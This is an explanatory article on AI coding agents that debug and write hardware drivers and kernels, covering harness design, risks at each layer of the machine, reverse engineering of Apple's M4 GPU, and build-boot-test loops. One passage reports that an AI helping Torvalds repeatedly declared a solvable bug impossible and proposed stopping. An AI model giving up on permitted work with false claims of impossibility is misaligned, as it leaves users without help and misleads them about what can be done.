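# AI coding agents that experiment on the hardware they run on: how they work, what they can break and how they are contained

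## Agents, harnesses and the machine they run on

A coding agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by issuing commands to a computer, reading the results and choosing the next command. Programmers adopted these agents to write and test software, where a mistake usually results in a failed build. By 2025 some programmers were also using them to work on hardware. The agent reads the state of a device, writes or repairs the code that operates it, restarts the machine and checks whether the device works. The device may sit on a test bench beside the computer that runs the agent, or it may be part of that computer, in which case the agent is changing the machine it depends on.

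In *When Your Budget Laptop Needs a Custom Kernel*, Pokhilko describes a typical job. He bought a mini-laptop for 250 euros and replaced Windows with Linux, but the screen went blank whenever the graphics driver started. A driver is the code that operates one kind of device. It is usually part of the kernel, the core of an operating system, which has full control of memory and devices. Pokhilko spent two months on the fault by hand, rebuilding the kernel with one option after another until he could write a patch that made the driver skip one step. The patch brought the picture back, but the laptop could no longer sleep and wake.

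In 2026 he gave his notes and the laptop to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and this time the investigation led to a table in the laptop's graphics firmware. The table made the driver send a 0 on a particular pin to reset the display panel, after which the panel never turned on. Changing two bytes so that the driver sent a 1 instead fixed both the screen and the sleep problem. Pokhilko does not say in his slides whether Claude Code ran on the laptop or on another computer. Where it ran made little difference to the repair, but it would have mattered a good deal if something had gone wrong.

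### The agent loop

A model only produces text, so a second program, the harness, runs the commands the model generates, returns the output, keeps the notes and applies the permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, a list of the available tools and a short description of the environment, such as the current directory, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call. The shell is the most important tool here, and it takes a command, a directory to run it in and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

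If a laptop's screen is blank, the agent might first read the kernel's log. On Pokhilko's machine, that log had four lines showing that the graphics driver had failed to set a pin. Once those lines are in the prompt, the agent could sensibly dump the firmware table that mentions the pin. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that the agent can help with anything a person can do from the command line. On Linux, that includes compiling a new kernel and rebooting into it.

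The model retains nothing between requests, so Codex sends the whole conversation each time. When the conversation nearly fills the context window, the most text the model can process at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. During a long search through kernel logs, the agent can therefore lose details that it hasn't written to a file.

### What a command can reach

The harm a wrong command does depends on which layer of the machine it reaches. An owner's usual last resort is to reinstall the operating system, which fixes mistakes at some layers but not others.

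An agent limited to the files in the user's own account can rewrite source code, compile a driver, change desktop settings and delete family photographs. Reinstalling the software fixes the settings, but the user needs a backup to recover the photographs.

Root is the administrator's account, and the command `sudo` lets an ordinary user run commands with its powers. With root, the agent can alter any file on the disk, including those the machine needs to start. Owners grant it readily. *Vibe-troubleshooting on Linux* (olekgor, 2025) describes a new Lenovo laptop that lost its Wi-Fi after every sleep. An agent took five minutes to trace the fault to the Wi-Fi chip's driver and firmware. Once it had `sudo`, it took two more to install a system service that applied a permanent workaround. Reinstalling the operating system would remove a bad service, but it would not recover data lost through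 a bad change to the partition table, which records how the disk is divided.

Root can also load a kernel module, a piece of code that joins the running kernel, and many drivers are modules. An error in an ordinary program normally ends that program, while an error in a module can halt the whole machine or overwrite memory that belongs to something else. In *Using Claude Code to modernize a 25-year-old kernel driver*, Brant let Claude Code update an abandoned tape-drive driver by itself while the only feedback was compiler output. Loading the module needed root, so he did that himself and pasted the kernel's log into the conversation. Restarting the machine normally clears a faulty module from memory, and reinstalling the operating system removes one that loads at every start.

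Graphics drivers run on both sides of this boundary. *Tales of the M1 GPU* (2022), from Asahi Linux, the project that brings Linux to Apple's own chips, explains that the kernel part manages memory and decides when to send work to the graphics chip, while a part outside the kernel submits lists of commands to it. A mistake in the outer part is more likely to garble the picture than crash the machine.

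Drivers operate a device through its registers, which are addresses that software reads to check the device's state or writes to control it. Sometimes another program sits between the driver and the hardware. On Apple's chips, for example, the kernel driver communicates with software running on the graphics processor, according to Ho's *I Came, I Prompted, I Left Part 2*. Most registers lose their contents when the power goes off, so switching the machine off and on clears a wrong value from them, and reinstalling software is unnecessary.

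The exception is a write that damages a component while the written value is in effect. ZeroClaw's *Hardware subsystem*, the manual for an agent program that controls boards and sensors, warns that writing to unfamiliar device addresses can damage sensors, and that setting a pin to one level while an outside circuit drives it to the opposite level damages the pin. Software could not repair either kind of damage. The manual reports no actual case.

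The bootloader is the program that selects and starts the kernel when the machine is switched on. On a PC it is normally stored on the disk. Hardware experiments constantly involve it, and Pokhilko remarks that changing its options became routine. A wrong entry can leave the machine unable to boot, as happened to one desktop computer in 2024 after an agent's changes. The owner's files are still on the disk, and a rescue disk or a reinstallation makes the machine bootable again. Many embedded boards store the bootloader in a memory chip on the board, where a bad write is as serious as a bad firmware write.

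Firmware is software stored in a device's own memory. It survives a reinstallation of the operating system, and so does any mistake in it. ZeroClaw's manual warns that a bad firmware image can brick a board. Strictly, a bricked board is one that an ordinary owner has no way to start, but engineers often use the word more loosely. *AI Agents Can Run Real Test Hardware Now* (Celep, 2026), for example, describes a test board that "bricks" after a bad flash and that the agent revives by turning the power off and on again.

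Some of what engineers call firmware is stored as a file on the disk, and the driver sends it to the device at every start. The log from Pokhilko's laptop shows the graphics driver loading one such file. His two-byte repair is just as easy to undo, because the patched table is also a file. The bootloader passes the file's name to the driver, and the original table in the laptop stays unchanged. If the patch had been wrong, he could have removed one boot option and restarted. Writing the same two bytes to the laptop's firmware chip would have been much riskier, since a failed write could have stopped the laptop from starting.

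### Where the harness runs

The target device is the machine, board or peripheral whose hardware the agent is investigating or changing. An on-device agent's harness runs on the target itself. *The “Linux Experience” I Was Used To* quotes an owner's request to such an agent: "I'd like you to fix linux sleep on this laptop". A tethered agent's harness runs on a second computer, which controls the target over a cable or network, or runs it as a virtual machine.

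In a mixed case, the harness runs on one computer and the agent logs in to another by SSH, the standard way to open a command line over a network. In *Claude Code Off the Laptop*, k4therin2 gave Claude Code on a MacBook the address of an old Windows gaming machine, and the agent began turning it into a home server by shrinking the Windows partition. This agent is tethered by definition, but it can inspect and change the target only through the target's own operating system.

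When the target crashes, an on-device agent stops with it. The model usually runs on a provider's servers and is unharmed, but the harness, which holds the conversation, goes down with the machine. Somebody has to restart both the machine and the harness, and the agent can resume only from what was saved to disk. Driver work involves many restarts even when nothing crashes. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug* (2026) reports that Torvalds, the creator of Linux, went through 18 kernel boots for a single graphics bug, with an AI doing much of the debugging. An on-device agent that reaches its model over the network can also stop itself without a crash if it disables the network card, because its next request to the model will fail. One wrong step in olekgor's Wi-Fi repair could have done that.

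A tethered agent keeps running when the machine it is testing crashes. *Dragging the Microsoft Surface table from 2008 to 2026 with Claude* describes writing a modern Windows driver for the camera card in an 18-year-old touch-screen table. Claude Code ran on a Linux computer, and the Windows system under test ran in a virtual machine on it. Windows crashed on the first attempt to load the driver and 31 more times after that. The agent could force a reset each time, and in one overnight run of about five hours, while the owner slept, it got the driver to pass its whole test suite, although the pictures from the cameras were still garbled. An agent connected only by SSH would also have survived those crashes, but each one would have broken its connection, and it could have told only that the target had stopped answering.

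Where an agent runs limits what it can observe. An on-device agent can read everything the running system reports about itself, such as logs, device lists and driver states, but it cannot observe the machine before the kernel starts or after it fails. Celep, whose firm Linutronix builds test laboratories, considers access to a board's console, power and boot media non-negotiable when the operating system is down, "which is exactly when you are testing". A tethered agent has that access only if somebody has wired it up. In the Surface project, a kernel debugger monitored the test system over a virtual serial line. An SSH login alone does not provide this kind of monitoring.

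Some failures don't appear in any log. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026), which connected agents to a bench of radios, gives the example of a timer that is off by half a percent. The code compiles and runs without error, but the receiver rejects every packet. An agent that sees only its code and the text its tools return cannot tell that anything is wrong, wherever its harness runs. Shah and colleagues therefore attached measuring instruments to the bench. An on-device agent can have instruments too. Tom's Hardware's *Old MacBook uses a mirror, webcam, and AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that watches its own laptop's screen through a webcam and a mirror.

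The arrangements differ most in what a mistake can destroy. An on-device agent works on the same machine as its owner's documents, passwords and keys, and it can also break its own harness. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of agents that run on their users' computers, found that every stage of these agents runs with the same privileges on the host. No boundary inside the program stops a fault in one part from affecting the rest. In Celep's laboratory, by contrast, the agent can reach only the board it has reserved, and the network blocks every other connection. This is a vendor's description of its own design, but the principle does not depend on the agent behaving well.

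Tethering protects the second computer and its contents. It does little for the target, since a bad firmware image sent over a cable can still brick the board. The SSH setup can put more at risk than either of the others. Unless k4therin2 had restricted the agent on the MacBook, a mistake could have affected the files there as well as the gaming machine's disk.

### Why owners accept the risk

Most people with a faulty laptop have no other laptop and no laboratory. Celep's design requires a small computer beside the boards, a private network, a registry of devices, a login system and enforced reservations. The Surface project needed three virtual machines. An on-device agent needs only an installed program and a password. It often replaces a chat window, where the owner has to copy commands from the chat to the laptop and error messages back. "Why work as a copy-paste machine if I have an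 agent?" asks olekgor. Brant's experience weakens this argument somewhat, because he did the copying by hand once the work required root access and still had a working driver after two evenings.

The stronger reason is that the fault is often specific to one machine. Phoronix's *Claude Code / AI Shows Potential For Reverse-Engineering Hardware For Linux Support* reports that Christian Schaller of Red Hat had Claude Code repair the camera support on his own ThinkPad, where the camera was producing dark pictures. An emulator has no such camera. During his months of working by hand, Pokhilko used an emulator to check that each stripped-down kernel would start. He then had to move to the laptop, because the emulator had neither the laptop's display panel nor its faulty table.

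These are owners' accounts of repairs that mostly worked, so they are poor evidence of how often such sessions end badly. On olekgor's third attempt, the agent found no clean solution, but a quick search of a help forum turned one up. Owners of cheap or unusual machines may not have a model name to search for. When Pokhilko queried his laptop for its motherboard's manufacturer, product name and serial number, every field returned "Default string".

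## How agents work out undocumented hardware

Manufacturers often do not publish instructions for operating their hardware. Apple, for example, has not published a specification for how drivers should communicate with the graphics processors in its chips. An agent writing such a driver must learn from the device or from software that already operates it. The usual methods, from least to most risky, are to list devices and read logs, record the traffic between the vendor's driver and the device, replay the recording, remove parts of the recording until the replay stops working, and write new values to the device's registers.

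Engineers used all of these methods long before agents existed. Agents now do much of the repetitive work, but in the best-documented case, a Linux graphics driver for Apple's M4 chip, an agent also spent over a week on a recording it never managed to use.

### Listing devices and reading logs

An operating system keeps a list of the devices it has found, usually with each one's maker, model number and driver. Reading this list is about the safest thing an agent can do, and it can prevent a lot of wasted work. toml0006, a blogger who wanted to control an old disc changer over FireWire, asked Claude to find the device. Claude pointed out that the current version of macOS had dropped FireWire, so no driver would have helped on that computer. On a 2012 Mac mini with an older macOS, one listing command over SSH showed the changer as two devices. Claude also found a blog post by someone who had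 already probed the signals between the changer's internal boards, and the project started from that post.

Lists and logs tell an agent what is present and which step failed. They seldom tell it which commands the device accepts.

Reading a register can affect the device, unlike reading a log, because the request goes to the device itself rather than to text the kernel has already stored. Many devices clear a warning flag as soon as software reads it. A serial port's receive register returns the oldest waiting byte and drops it from the queue. If an agent reads either of these while the normal driver is running, the driver misses the warning or the byte, and the agent may then investigate a fault it caused. Some devices on the PCI bus, which connects most cards inside a PC, crash when software reads undefined parts of their configuration data. On many laptop and phone chips, reading a register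 in a part of the chip that is switched off can freeze the whole machine. Dumping a large range of unknown addresses can therefore disrupt the hardware even though the agent writes nothing. It is safer to begin with registers an existing driver already reads.

### Recording a driver that already works

When a device works under Windows or macOS, an agent can learn how to operate it from the vendor's driver. A recording of the driver's traffic contains the commands it sends, in order, and the device's responses. The risk is low because every command comes from software that the vendor has tested on that hardware.

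USB devices are the easiest to record, since all their traffic passes through one connection. Christian Schaller, whose laptop camera appeared in the previous section, also owned a Plustek film scanner with a revised chipset that the Linux driver did not support. Phoronix reports that he gave Claude Code access to a Windows virtual machine with the vendor's driver, where the agent captured and inspected the USB traffic. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Code reverse-engineerizza hardware Windows e crea driver Linux funzionanti*, the agent compared those recordings with the traffic from its own tests on Linux and produced recognisable scans within hours. Meanwhile, SANE, the project that maintains Linux scanner drivers, had independently added support for the scanner. This made Schaller's driver partly redundant, but the driver shows that the method worked on a device that people could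 also get working by ordinary means.

This kind of job probably suits an agent because comparing the two recordings gives it a specific place to look, the command where they differ, much as a compiler error does in ordinary programming. Schaller has since published hw-harness, a set of tools that records the original driver, repeats the operation with the new one and lists the differences.

The laptop camera had no cable that he could easily tap. For built-in devices like this, his method relies on what Windows stores about them, including the registry and the ACPI tables, which the computer's firmware uses to describe its hardware to the operating system. The camera repair changed both the kernel driver and libcamera, a library outside the kernel that processes the pictures, and went to the two projects for review.

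Graphics drivers need a different recorder. Rosenzweig explains in *Dissecting the Apple M1 GPU, part I* that in earlier work on Linux and Android, developers typically injected a small library into a test program to record what the program's part of the driver sent to the kernel. That method misses the traffic between the kernel and the device. Recording that traffic requires a recorder beneath the kernel, in a hypervisor, which is a program that runs an operating system inside a virtual machine and can intercept its access to the hardware.

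The Asahi Linux developers had used a hypervisor of this kind on Apple's earlier chips. It stopped working on the M4 because Apple had changed how its newer chips start and protect themselves, according to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть за месяц помогла написать графический драйвер для Mac M4*. Cody Ho wrote a replacement. The Asahi developers have also been solving this problem, and on 27 October 2026 Peter (2026) showed macOS running on an M5 under the project's hypervisor. He described the result as effectively three virtual machines, one for macOS and its programs and the other two for Apple's security software.

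A recording shows only what the vendor's driver did during that session, and it contains values without their meanings. Ho and his partner Niklas Sheth found instructions and features in Apple's hardware that Apple's driver never used, so no recording of the driver could have revealed them.

### Replaying a recording and cutting it down

Ho and Sheth wrote their graphics driver in 2026, first on a MacBook Neo with Apple's A18 Pro chip and later on the M4 Mac mini. The kernel driver on these machines prepares data structures in memory that it shares with firmware on the graphics processor, then signals the firmware to act on them. The structures contain pointers, the memory addresses of other structures. Fields that belong to the driver are interleaved with fields that belong to the firmware, which the driver must not change. Ho counts one and a half times as many structures and twice as many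 pointers on the A18 Pro as on the M1.

He told OpenAI's agent Codex to follow the method that had worked for the M1: observe what macOS did, replay it, and then do the same with new code. Codex took "replay" more literally than he had expected. It ran macOS under the hypervisor, waited for the first signal to the firmware and saved the graphics processor's entire memory state. After a reboot, it restored that state, sent the signal and found that the output pages had changed, which meant the hardware had done the work without macOS.

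Codex then tried to generate the saved structures in code, following the pointers from one to the next. Over many experiments it copied fewer and fewer pages from the recording, until its own code built everything.

A successful replay shows that a recording contains enough to make the hardware act. The agent can then remove parts of the recording to find out which ones the hardware needs. If the output is still correct without a page, the firmware did not need that page for that task. If not, the agent has to work out what the page contained and build it. The result holds only for the case the agent tested, since a structure that is not needed to draw one triangle may be needed to draw a scene with many objects.

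Replaying the vendor's values is riskier than recording them, because an address that was valid in the recording may point to something else during replay. The most likely result is a crash, which a restart usually clears. Replay also works badly once a device has begun to change its own state. Codex got the right result when it prepared drawing work before starting the firmware, but when it submitted work afterwards, the firmware acknowledged the work and discarded it.

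The problem took a few days, and Codex did not find the cause until Ho stepped in. He saw that it was trying to replay a recording from late in the session, after many earlier events had changed the firmware's state. He told it to use the first recording after the start instead, and it found almost immediately that its code left out a one-byte descriptor.

### The 336 MB recording

The worst delay came with compute work, which is calculation on the graphics processor that does not draw anything. On a Mac with its normal desktop, compute work runs only after a lot of drawing. Codex took a long time to get a clean recording of a compute job, and the one it got was 336 MB and full of structures left over from the desktop. Codex spent a long time trying to replay the recording and more than a week trying to build the structures by studying it, but neither attempt worked.

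Ho takes part of the blame. Compute seemed simpler than drawing, so he had expected it to take a few hours and had not divided the task into steps.

The solution came from another Codex session and was to make a new recording rather than trim the 336 MB one. Ho started macOS in single-user mode, which has no desktop and so produces no drawing work. As soon as Apple's graphics software became available, a background program started a tiny compute program that Ho and Sheth had supplied. The hypervisor recorded that one job and very little else. Codex analyzed the new recording within a few hours and had compute working within a few days.

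The agent could not explain why its original compute code had failed, and Ho says the working and broken versions look very similar. The method can therefore produce a working driver without anyone understanding a particular fault, which leaves later maintainers with no explanation to rely on if the fault returns.

The last major obstacle was the partial render. The graphics processor stores a scene's geometry in a buffer, and when the buffer is too small, the driver must either enlarge it or have the processor draw the scene in parts. A recording of a simple scene would not show this case. Ho ranks it among the hardest things to work out, even though he had learned by then to start with the smallest recording he could make.

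### What the people did and how long it took

The agents ran experiments, compared memory contents, tried to reproduce commands and wrote parts of the driver. Ho was impressed by Codex's judgement about when to test the hardware further and when to make a new recording. People chose the target, supplied the hypervisor, checked the agents' progress and redirected them. A friend documented some of Apple's software components so that Ho and Sheth could write their own versions without examining Apple's.

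ilsoftware.it's report on the driver describes agents that persisted with false leads or took on very complex problems before the essential ones. Antipov writes that models gave wrong explanations for faults and could not find the cause by themselves. The two failures that Ho describes in most detail both began with a poor recording. Further analysis had not helped in either case, but a better recording did within hours or days. An agent that is making no progress will often keep analysing the data it has, so its supervisor may do better to ask whether that data is worth analysing.

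In describing these recordings, Ho does not say which computer ran Codex. The procedure suits a tethered agent because the Mac had to restart between recording and replay, and it ran without its normal desktop during the compute recording.

Ho and Sheth built the program-side half of the driver one feature at a time, without first documenting the whole processor. They ran tests published by Khronos, the body that defines the OpenGL graphics standard, to find a missing feature, added it and moved on to the next. Mesa, the open-source project behind most Linux graphics drivers, already supplied much of the general code.

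The whole driver took about a month. Ho had hoped to finish in days, and he says such a project normally takes years. A month is remarkably short for a first working version, but it does not measure how much faster an agent completes the same job, because the earlier human project differed in scope and starting point. Rosenzweig (2025), who began on the M1 in December 2020 between university coursework and a job, drew her first triangle within a few weeks. The years went into the work after that, and the Asahi drivers for the M1 and M2 now support OpenGL 4.6, a much later version than the one Ho and Sheth had reached. Ho and Sheth also had a proven method to follow, and Ho had finished the hypervisor before the month began. However, their firmware was more complicated than the M1's, and Ho found the existing notes on it of little use.

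The driver is part of Gravity Linux, which released an early test version for the M4 Mac mini in September 2026. The project used GPT-6 Astra, in Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1, in Claude Code, according to Phoronix's *Gravity Linux Aims To Provide A Nice Experience For Apple M4 & Newer*. The system could not sleep, and it sometimes failed to shut down or restart. The standard Linux kernel offered far less on this chip. Version 7.4 could start an M4 Mac and show a text console, as Phoronix's *Initial Support For The Apple M4 & Apple A18 Pro* reports, but most other features were missing. Ho says the graphics driver needs serious testing, rework and human review before the main Linux projects could accept it.

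### Writing new values to registers

When an agent writes values that don't appear in any recording of the vendor's driver, it may discover what a single bit does or find a function that the driver never uses. It may also put the device into a state that its designers never tested.

A cautious agent starts with a recording that works, changes one field, runs it again and compares the results. Ho and Sheth's agents did this often, and Ho says that everything he and Sheth learned about the program-side half on the M4 and A18 Pro came from testing the hardware directly. Much of this work concerned instructions in small programs that run on the graphics processor. A bad instruction there can still crash the machine, but it is likely to do less harm than a bad value in a register that controls power or clock speed.

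Changing one value at a time does not suit every device. Apple's video decoder receives its whole program through a single register, according to Phoronix's *Apple Video Decode Driver Posted For Upstream Linux Kernel Review*. Its Linux driver has to write the values in the right order and wait whenever the hardware falls behind. An agent would learn almost nothing by sending one experimental value to that register. A full list of the values the vendor's driver wrote would not be enough without their order and timing.

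When a wrong value could cause physical harm, people can set a limit before the experiments start. Gravity Linux caps speaker volume for safety, so neither an agent nor a user can find the speakers' real limit by exceeding it.

### Writing a specification first

Some hardware has no public manual but has a working driver with public source code for another operating system. Vladimir Varankin wanted to run FreeBSD, a Unix-like system, on his 2016 MacBook Pro, but FreeBSD had no driver for the laptop's Broadcom Wi-Fi chip, while Linux did. *How AI Helped One Developer Build a MacBook WiFi Driver for FreeBSD* recounts how he first asked Claude to port the Linux driver using LinuxKPI, a layer of code that imitates Linux functions on FreeBSD. Claude ran into functions that LinuxKPI did not provide, and the driver repeatedly caused kernel panics, which are crashes that halt the whole system.

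Varankin started over. He had an agent called Pi write an 11-chapter specification of how the chip works, down to individual bits. He then had other agents, including Codex and Claude's Opus model, check it for errors against the Linux source code. In a new project, an agent used the specification to write a FreeBSD driver without LinuxKPI. The agent built, loaded and tested the driver on a virtual machine over SSH, and recorded its main decisions in a file. When the driver crashed the virtual machine, a reboot took seconds and Varankin's own computer was unaffected. The resulting driver could find networks and join those with ordinary WPA2 passwords on the 2.4 and 5 GHz bands, but it was still unstable.

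The separation helped because a Linux driver mixes facts about the chip with Linux kernel conventions, such as how the kernel allocates memory and passes on network packets. Only the facts about the chip apply on FreeBSD. During the direct port, Claude had to separate the two while trying to make the code run, and a panic could come from the copied code, the imitation layer or a mismatch between them. The agents could correct mistakes about the chip in the specification before any code ran in a kernel, and the agent that wrote the driver could use FreeBSD's own functions throughout. A specification on disk also survives when the harness shortens a long conversation, which matters in a project with many sessions.

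The case is not a clean test of the idea, because Varankin dropped LinuxKPI at the same time, and sk mentions the test loop and the decision file only for the second attempt. Either difference may account for part of the improvement. The specification could also be accurate because its details could be drawn from a working driver. Ho and Sheth had no such driver for the M4. An ordinary port might have been simpler, because OpenBSD, a close relative of FreeBSD, had long had a driver for this family of chips.

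Varankin (2026), in *Rebuilding brcmfmac Wi-Fi driver with the help of AI*, told FreeBSD's developers that he was not proposing the code for inclusion and did not believe AI could yet produce something reliable "in one go". A reader asked how long it would take to make a version for the Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer whose Wi-Fi chip uses a different kind of connection. About two weeks later, Varankin reported that the Pi had joined his home network and reached the internet. He called the code "a mess", and it required patches to the standard kernel and to the file that lists the board's devices for the kernel.

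Varankin also explains in his messages that he chose to have part of the driver written in Zig, a newer programming language, because he was more comfortable with it and expected to understand the generated code more easily. It caused trouble with the kernel's linker, the tool that joins pieces of compiled code, and he removed it during the Raspberry Pi work. Second-hand accounts of such projects can easily credit an agent with a person's decisions, as sk's did in reporting that the agents independently chose Zig for about 5 per cent of the driver.

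Separating the two stages also has an older, legal purpose. In clean-room development, one person studies the original product and writes a description, and another person, who has never seen the original, writes new code from that description to avoid copying protected code. The owner of the Surface table had Claude divide its work into discovery and implementation for this reason. It is less clear what the separation proves when models do both jobs, because a model may have read the original code during training, and starting a new session does not undo that training. Some programmers accused Varankin's project of using a model to get around the licence on the Linux code.

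Asahi Linux bans substantial contributions from generative models, citing concerns about copyright, the origin of code and the reverse engineering of Apple's components. Gravity Linux split from Asahi over the ban. It accepts such contributions if the contributor discloses them, but no person or model that has studied the decompiled code of an Apple component may use that knowledge directly to write its replacement. The project can demand the agents' logs and prompts to check where the code came from. Ho and Sheth have published all the experiments behind their driver so that anyone can check the origin of its code.

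## Building, booting and testing a kernel in a loop

An agent must test its theories about a device with code, much of which runs in the kernel. Kernel code is slower to test than an ordinary program because even a one-line change may require the agent to rebuild the kernel and restart the machine. A bad change can also crash the machine before it records anything useful.

This can go on for a long time. Torvalds's search for his graphics bug took 24 patches, which added more and more debugging output, according to Linuxiac. The driver for his Intel graphics card calculated where a reserved area of the card's memory began, rounded that address up to a multiple of 128 KiB and treated everything below it as free. The start of the reserved area could therefore be used as ordinary memory. The screen went black because the program that draws the desktop failed at its first job and the login manager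 kept restarting it. The fix was to round down instead of up.

### The cycle

Engineers and agents follow much the same steps:

1. Write down the hypothesis and the result that would support or refute it.
2. Edit the code, changing as little as possible.
3. Build the module or the kernel.
4. Load the module, or install the new kernel beside the old one.
5. Reboot if the change requires it, and check that the new code is what is now running.
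6. Run the test.
7. Collect the logs, including any that survived a crash.
8. Keep the change or revert it, record the result and go back to step 1.

DAPLab at Columbia University has automated a version of this cycle for Linux kernel crashes. Its agent reads the traces and logs from a crash, generates hypotheses about where the fault is, applies a patch and tests it on a platform called kGym, repeating these steps until the crash no longer occurs. This method suits repeatable crashes because the agent can easily check whether the crash still occurs. A driver for a new device has no single result to check, so the agent has to choose a test for each hypothesis.

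Compiling is the easiest way to get feedback in the cycle, since a mistake that the compiler catches never reaches the kernel. A single module often builds in seconds, while a whole kernel can take from a few minutes to more than an hour. In *Linux Kernel Development with Codex CLI*, Vaughan recommends adding a hook that runs the kernel's style checker after every edit and returns the violations to the agent. He also warns that Codex's sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can touch, prevents the agent from loading a module into the running kernel. The agent therefore has to work outside the sandbox for step 4, which Vaughan advises doing in a virtual machine or on a dedicated test machine.

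The check in step 5 is easy to skip. If the bootloader still selects the old kernel by default, the agent can build a new kernel, reboot, and mistake the old kernel's test results for the new one's. `uname -r` prints the running kernel's version. Developers can also have the build add an identifier for the exact source code to that version, so the agent can match each result to the code that produced it.

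Reverting failed attempts matters because what they leave behind can affect later results. In the Surface project, Claude's first code for fetching camera pictures just copied the data. Claude later became convinced that this was wrong, replaced it with a more complicated conversion and spent hours debugging the replacement. A raw dump of the data then showed that the simple copy had been right, and the fix was to delete the new code. An agent that saves each attempt in version control, with the evidence for it, can at least return quickly to the last good version.

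An agent also needs a rule for when to stop. In the commit message quoted by Willison (2026), Torvalds recalls that the AI "several times stated flat out that this was impossible and unsolvable" and suggested writing a report instead. It kept adding and analysing debugging code when he pushed it. Without him, the search would probably have ended with the report. Ho's agent made the opposite mistake when it spent more than a week on a recording it could not use. A fixed number of attempts, after which the harness alerts a person, would not prevent either mistake, but the model would no longer decide alone whether to continue.

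### When a module reload is enough

Some experiments need neither a reload nor a reboot. In March 2026 Anush Elangovan, a vice-president at AMD, published an experimental driver for Radeon graphics chips that Claude Code had written in Python. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon Linux userland driver in Python*, the driver runs outside the kernel and sends commands through AMD's existing kernel driver, which it leaves unchanged. The agent can try a new version just by running the program again. This works only if the kernel driver already offers the functions the experiment needs.

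If the agent changes a driver that Linux loads as a module, it can unload the old copy and load the new one within seconds, provided the old copy is not in use and cleans up properly when unloaded. A graphics driver is in use while the desktop is on the screen, and the driver for the system disk is always in use. A module that has crashed often cannot be unloaded, because the kernel still counts it as in use. Linux has an option to force the removal, but the kernel may then call code that is no longer in memory.

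A reboot is required after a change to the kernel itself, including drivers built into the kernel image and most build options, or to anything the bootloader passes to the kernel, such as the patched firmware table that repaired Pokhilko's laptop. Torvalds needed only 18 boots for 24 patches, which suggests that he tested some of them together. This saves time when the patches only add debugging output, but it is a poor way to test attempted repairs because the agent cannot tell which one made the difference.

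A reload or a new kernel does not necessarily reset the device. In *Bug Bounty*, Trifonov (2025) describes graphics cards in his company's servers that occasionally stopped responding, usually after virtual machines had used them for a few days. Only rebooting the whole server brought them back. Some devices stay powered during an ordinary restart and come back in the same bad state, so the machine has to be switched off completely.

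Linux can also use kexec to start a new kernel directly from the old one, which saves time by skipping the firmware's startup work. Igalia's *Presenting kdumpst, or how to collect kernel crash logs on Arch Linux* explains that common PC and ARM machines have no standard way to reset the devices on the PCI bus during this jump, so each driver has to restart its own device properly, and some fail to. When an agent is testing a driver, any failure could therefore come from the kexec jump rather than the change being tested. The agent should repeat any surprising result after a full restart before acting on it.

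Sometimes the reboot is unreliable, as it was in Gravity Linux's first test release for the M4 Mac mini. Phoronix quotes the project's advice to use the power button. A person at the desk can easily do that, but an agent working alone on that machine could get stuck at step 5 even if it had made no mistake.

### Resuming after a reboot

Every reboot stops an on-device agent's harness. To continue without human help, the agent needs notes on disk, a record of the last attempt and a service that restarts the harness.

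The notes should contain the goal, the facts established so far, the attempts that failed and the next step. Claude Code and Codex can reopen a saved conversation, but after a crash it ends at the command that crashed the machine, without that command's output. A separate file is easier to check. Baccala (2026), in *Debugging a Microkernel with AI Agents*, used a SQLite database, which is stored in an ordinary file, to track the work of several Claude Code agents on GNU Mach, a small kernel. In less than a week the agents found and fixed seven bugs, and the kernel went from passing 1 of 11 tests to 14 of 14.

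A crash can also erase an agent's notes. Linux may hold newly written data in memory for half a minute before writing it to disk, so notes written just before a risky command are the most likely to be lost. Running `sync` before the command forces the data onto the disk. Keeping the notes outside the source directory also protects them from commands that revert the code.

On most Linux systems, systemd, the program that starts background services at boot, can also start the harness. The service has to wait for the network if the model runs on a provider's servers, and it has to instruct the model to read the notes first. There may be nobody present to approve commands at that point, so the owner must decide beforehand what the agent can do without approval.

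The record of the last attempt prevents an endless loop. Suppose the notes give "load the new module" as the next step, and the module crashes the machine. The service restarts the harness, and the agent reads the notes, loads the module and crashes the machine again. To avoid this, the agent records each attempt as started before making it, along with the boot identifier, which Linux generates anew at every boot. If an attempt is still marked as started after a restart and has an old boot identifier, the machine went down during it. The agent can then look for evidence of a crash instead of repeating the command. A planned reboot needs its own mark, or the agent will mistake it for a crash.

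Linux's networking developers have test machines that do part of this without an AI. In a console log from netdev (2026), a machine starts a standard Fedora kernel, and a worker program compares that kernel's version with the one the next test requires. The versions differ, so the machine uses kexec to start the required kernel, whose first message appears about five seconds later. The required version has to be stored where the worker can find it after a restart, and an on-device agent could keep it in its notes. Starting from a standard kernel each time also gives the machine a dependable kernel to return to if the experimental one crashes.

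All of this works only if the machine can start, reach the network and run the harness. If a new kernel prevents any of these, the notes remain intact but the agent cannot read them, and recovery depends on a fallback kernel, remote power control or a person.

### How crash evidence survives

The kernel keeps its newest messages in memory, and in a crash many of them never reach the disk. *Stripping, Compiling, Linking, Then Somehow, Loading the Driver!* (2026), an account of driver work on FreeBSD, describes a typical case in which the developer's SSH session froze, the machine came back two or three minutes later, and the kernel's log had been wiped. The developer could conclude from the empty log only that the machine had fully rebooted.

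Some kernel errors don't restart the machine. Igalia describes an oops as the error state the kernel enters when it finds a bad condition, such as an invalid memory address, and a panic as the action it takes in response. Depending on its settings, Linux may continue after an oops, but an agent can't trust the results of tests run in a damaged kernel. For experiments, it is better to make every oops cause a panic and every panic cause a restart after a few seconds. Without the second setting, the machine may stay stopped after a panic until someone restarts it by hand.

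A serial console sends each message out of the machine as the kernel prints it, and a second computer has to record the messages. This makes it the natural choice for a tethered agent but awkward for a lone laptop, especially since most laptops no longer have a serial port. In Celep's example, a board's kernel hangs before any ordinary program starts, and the agent works out the problem from the console output, corrects the timing and tries again.

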